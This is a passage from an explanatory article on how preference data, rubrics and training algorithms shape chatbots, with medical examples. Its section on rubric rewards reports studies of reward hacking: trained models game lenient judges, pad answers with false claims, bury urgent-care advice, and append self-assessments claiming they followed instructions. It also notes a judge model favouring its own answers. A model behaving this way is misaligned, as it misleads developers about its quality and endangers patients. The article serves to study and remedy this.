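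Averages also hide larger effects. With PPO, coding scores were 2.9 points higher on average and safety scores 2.3 points higher, while truthfulness scores were 2.5 points lower. On the Nectar data, PPO raised the coding score from 39.0 to 45.6, which might matter much more to a software company than the 0.3-point gain in the overall average.

The largest improvement in mathematics also came from changing the training. Ivison and colleagues combined PPO with a larger reward model and had the chatbot practise on questions from the training half of a school mathematics test. Its score rose from 46% to 62%. The practice questions are a kind of data, but nobody had to compare different answers to them, and DPO can't use questions without recorded answers.

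The most important development in training since then has been reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which has brought much larger gains and shown that the choice of algorithm can make a large difference. The chatbot attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method, without any preference data, had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, traces how developers moved from PPO for InstructGPT and Llama 2 to DPO for Llama 3, and calls the later rise of checkable rewards a "renaissance".

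This is a strong argument against the claim that data always matters more than the algorithm, but a weaker one against the claim that a clear standard must come first, because a program that checks answers is itself a very clear standard. It scores the same answer the same way every time and doesn't give higher scores for length. The method also depends on the check being correct, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified show that even programmers get checks wrong. No such check exists for a pharmacist's advice or a lawyer's memo, although developers have begun to use written criteria as rewards in these fields.

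The experiments on preference data test models on school mathematics, general knowledge, programming and everyday requests, mostly using fixed answers or automated judges, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a law firm would gain from better labels. The gain might be larger than in these tests, because untrained labellers make more mistakes in law, or smaller, because the model lacks legal knowledge that preference data can't supply.

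### General models and clinical products

Researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, raises a different doubt about whether specialist work on a model matters as much as starting with a better one.

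Systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench. They also answered 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had asked a GPT model during their work. Twelve physicians rated those answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, with three physicians judging each answer. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, gives these results:

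| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The physicians rated the clinical products no higher than the free summary above Google's search results. UpToDate refused 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The physicians found no significant difference in safety. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the researchers considered the clinical tools probably safe for routine use but not superior to the general models.

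The clinical products did not outperform the general models, as they should have if specialist data outweighed everything else. But their developers keep the underlying models and training secret, so the study can't separate the effects of data, method and model size. The study suggests that the general models may have benefited from broader training data and faster development. If so, data was important, but because it was broad rather than specialist.

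OpenEvidence demanded that the journal retract the study, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product, and that it had refused. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the results and the disclosures. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the journal's reviewers had raised a more general problem, that the general models had trained on the answers to the public tests. In response, the researchers added the doctors' questions, and two outside experts considered those the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, still thought general models had an advantage because they write more fluently.

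A second comparison soon reached the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written them. The 620 questions were ones that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and the answers came from OpenEvidence, newer versions of GPT and Claude, and the same Gemini model. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers more often than they rejected them, by a margin of 24.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had a margin of −21.1 points, and the other two were close to zero.

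Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company collected the data and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the participants had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin. Agreement between physicians was weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities they judged and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

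Each study took its clinical questions from existing users of one of the competing kinds of system. Doctors may ask OpenEvidence for the evidence on a drug and ask a general chatbot for help thinking through a difficult case, so each kind of system may have done best on its own users' questions. The scoring also differed, since the NYU physicians rated answers one at a time and the others compared answers with each other.

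The results conflict even on HealthBench questions, which both studies used. The NYU researchers used three language models as judges and found the general models at least 14 points ahead of OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 14.1 points. The difference in judges may not fully explain the conflict, because the products had changed between the studies. But Feng and colleagues also had language models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but ranked the others quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

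Tests of reward models can mislead developers in the same way. Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models, and the one that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the chatbot with the lowest average score. A study by He and colleagues compared two judges with RewardBench scores of 94.3 and 84.0, and training on the lower-scoring judge's labels gave better results. Liu and colleagues warn against judging a reward model by any single test. All this supports the claim that nobody can tell which data or method is better without an evaluation they trust.

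MedQA can no longer settle the dispute over clinical products. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that a new OpenEvidence model achieved the first perfect score on the test in September 2026. Two months earlier, the company had criticised the NYU researchers for using the same test. A hospital choosing between these products would learn more by collecting a few hundred questions from its own doctors, including those who use neither product, and having specialists judge the answers without knowing which product gave them.

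## Training models directly on written criteria

When no program can check an answer, engineers can have an automated judge score it against a rubric and use that score, instead of one from a reward model, as the reward in training. The pharmacy chain could then train its chatbot on its criteria without anyone comparing pairs of answers.

### From a rubric to a reward

The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. The judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share, as in PRBench's scoring:

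reward = Σ(weight × met) / Σ(weight)

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

Suppose the warfarin question has a four-item rubric. Answer A advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed and suggests paracetamol. Answer B allows ibuprofen with food, tells the customer to watch for bleeding, mentions paracetamol as an alternative and recommends asking a pharmacist about any new medicine.

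| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Tells the customer to check new medicines with a pharmacist | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Training would favour B, the dangerous answer, because a plain weighted sum has no blocking criteria.

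Engineers can instead give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark from 1 to 10. A sensible judge might give B a 2, because nothing else in the answer makes up for permitting ibuprofen. However, the engineers can't see which criterion lowered the mark, and the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

### The first results in medicine

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI compared training on a single overall mark with training on a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers. On HealthBench, the model trained on overall marks scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one whose judge had no rubric. The weighted sum did slightly worse than the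 overall mark. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for individual questions.

The researchers also compared sources of criteria, training on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing on 1,000 others:

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
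| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model shown a good answer wrote criteria about as useful as the physicians' own. Without seeing one, it wrote criteria that were hardly better than having the judge compare each answer with the reference, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than that comparison. Thomson Reuters' DeCE also extracts criteria from an expert's answer.

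### Checklists with the algorithm held fixed

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create preference data from written criteria. A language model read several answers of varying quality to each request and listed the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored two new answers on every item from 0 to 100, with help from code where a program could check the requirement. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one, and the model was trained on these preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

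Because the researchers used DPO throughout, they could change only the way of choosing the preferred answer. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests:

| How the researchers chose the preferred answer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
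| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title is too strong, since the Skywork reward model did better on both general tests, and much better on AlpacaEval. But the checklist was the only method that improved the model on all five tests in the study. Comparing the two judges is more informative, because they were the same model, with and without a checklist. The checklist added between 3.6 and 8.0 points.

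Checklists the model based on the request alone did as well on InFoBench as those it based on sample answers, but 2.5 points worse on FollowBench. This fits Husain and Shankar's advice to read outputs before writing rules.

### Physicians' criteria and models' criteria

The most direct comparison of expert-written and model-written criteria comes from Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria for 7,034 medical questions, and 111 physicians corrected them. One physician suggested changes, a second checked the result, and the criteria went back for another round if they disagreed. The researchers then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the drafts and on the corrected versions, using the same questions, algorithm and judge:

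| Criteria | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard questions | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' corrected versions | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |

The corrections helped on three of the four measures, but the uncorrected drafts produced most of the gain on the hard questions and did better on safety and ethics. The drafts also contained some expert judgement. Three physicians had chosen the better of two answers to each question, and GPT-5.1 was given the majority's choice when it wrote the criteria. The study therefore measures the value of correcting criteria, which is probably less than the full value of expert input.

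The physicians' work cost about $15,173, or $2.16 a question. It took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question, which is a short time for at least two people to review as many as 20 criteria. More careful work might have produced a larger gain.

Experts may not need to review every question. Lyu and colleagues condensed the corrected criteria into 119 general principles, such as stating clearly what a chatbot can't determine without an examination. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write new criteria for the same questions. A model trained on the new criteria scored 51.1 on HealthBench, level with one trained on the physicians' versions. Adding 16,872 questions raised the score to 52.9. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reduced physicians' criteria to 29 reusable ones. Training on these worked better than training on criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for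 each question, and about as well as training on the physicians' original criteria.

Outside medicine, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 expert-written tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling. The share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, nearly matching a model about 60 times its size without this training. Its scores on two tests by other organisations rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert data, and they report only one training run. They didn't train a model on machine-written criteria for the same tasks, so it is unclear how much the experts added.

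*RubricBench* reports a gap of about 27 points in judging accuracy between human-written and model-written criteria. One of its examples, a request that was impossible to fulfil, suggests one reason for the gap. The human criteria required the answer to admit that the request was impossible. The model's criteria checked for details such as particular software libraries, so a misleading answer passed and an honest one failed.

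### How training exposes gaps in a rubric

A rubric used only to check answers does not affect how the model writes them, but training on the rubric does. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

Gunjal and other Scale AI researchers later measured it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had three stronger models recheck its verdicts. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. Typically, GPT-4o-mini had passed a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, given credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a statement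 on roughly the right subject. With a better training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better judge could not compensate for criteria missing from the rubric. When given the rubric, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

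The weighting of the criteria may explain why. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. As training continued, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that a chief pharmacist, for example, can list the points a warfarin answer needs but not every false statement a longer answer might add.

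*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even sharper decline. After a model was trained on medical rubrics scored as a weighted sum, its score on detailed criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

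The researchers showed that they could have predicted this before training. They edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Language models wrote the training criteria in both of these studies. Physicians' criteria may be harder to exploit, since those in HealthBench give more than twice as much weight to what an answer should avoid, but they can still be exploited. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained a model on HealthBench itself. The model's reward rose while stronger judges found that it met less of the rubric, partly because the training judge gave credit for information that was completely missing.

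Some models learn to add text that appeals to the judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes one that ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 before training. In 56 of them it claimed to have followed the instructions. It also broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters, apparently because of the text it added around its answers.

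Training on written criteria doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training improved creative and practical writing, and judges without a rubric agreed that the trained model wrote better. Mehta and colleagues compared a sample of answers from before and after training and found no general decline in quality.

### Remedies

Penalties have had mixed results as a remedy for rubrics that only reward additions. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without criteria for common mistakes. They suspect that the model writing the criteria was bad at anticipating mistakes. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed early on that their model sometimes outlined an answer instead of giving one, so they added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

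In a weighted sum, a model can still offset a penalty by meeting other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore tests methods of combining criteria that limit this. One method groups related criteria and awards points only if the answer meets all of them. In the warfarin example, the first two criteria could form a group worth 7 points and the last two a group worth 5. Answer A would still score 0.58, but B would drop from 0.67 to 0.42, so training would favour A, the safe answer.

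| Version | Physicians' separate criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

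Limiting the length of answers hardly helped, so the long answers seem to have been a symptom rather than the cause of the loss. Changing how the criteria were combined, but not their wording, recovered up to 38% of the loss. The last version also gave each group of criteria a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. None of the versions returned to the untrained model's score of 54.1, partly because an answer can still gain points by adding material that satisfies another group.

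Other remedies change the criteria or the length of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some criteria at random at each step so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training, much as FrontierCode tests its rubrics by trying to get bad code past them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research suggesting that fixed criteria miss faults that emerge only as the model changes, which is a reason to update the criteria during training.

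Stopping early can also help, if the team knows when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it didn't reveal the decline. A more useful signal was how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it wrote with the rubric in view, which peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the strong judges' score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. They also tried using an AI agent to spot that moment in training logs.

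### Why the training rubric can't certify the result

Training can make a judge's measured error rates out of date. Suppose the pharmacy chain's judge wrongly passes 30% of bad answers before training, and the chatbot learns which kinds of bad answer get through. After training, the judge passes 70% of bad answers. If 77% of all answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of those, the observed pass rate will be about 89%. Correcting that rate with the old error rates gives an estimate that 91% of answers are good. The chain would think the chatbot had improved a great deal, when the share of good answers was 77% both before and after training.

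Using a different judge with the same rubric would fix only part of the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, strong judges preferred the worse answers when they followed the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge applied both the training criteria and a separate set, and only the separate set revealed the decline. A fair final test therefore needs new questions, separately written criteria and a different judge. Yang and colleagues tested their models on physicians' original criteria to avoid what they call "circular evaluation". But their 29 training criteria came from some of the same physicians' work, so their results on a second, unrelated medical test are more convincing.

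Language models did the final marking in all of these medical experiments. The strong judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they could still miss the same problems as the training judge. The pharmacy chain could check for this by having pharmacists compare answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric or knowing which answers are which, much as the bank tested its rubric for credit memos. If the pharmacists prefer the older answers even though those are shorter, the chain should take that seriously. It should add any resulting criteria to the training rubric and use different criteria for the next final test.

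### Standards or method

Moving from preference data to rubric rewards usually changes both the standard and the training method, so a gain can't be attributed to either one alone. Experiments that held one fixed are more useful. With the same judge and algorithm, adding a checklist clearly helped. With the same questions and algorithm, physicians' corrections raised the HealthBench score by 4.1 points. Both results support the view that better criteria produce better models.

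These results don't show that criteria matter more than method. Changing only how the criteria were combined moved the score on physicians' separate criteria by 10.7 points. In the same study, training the model to imitate example answers from the same medical dataset, with no reward, raised that score from 54.1 to 66.3, while training with the weighted sum cut it by more than half. But imitation gave the lowest score, 20.4%, in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. These figures come from different tests and can't be ranked against each other, but the differences are large enough to show that method still matters once the criteria exist.

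The way criteria combine is arguably part of the standard. It takes a clinician to know that good advice about fluids can't make up for failing to send a sick baby to hospital, and a rubric that leaves this out is incomplete, however well each item is worded. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a language model decided which criteria belonged together. The researchers didn't test whether physicians would have grouped them better.
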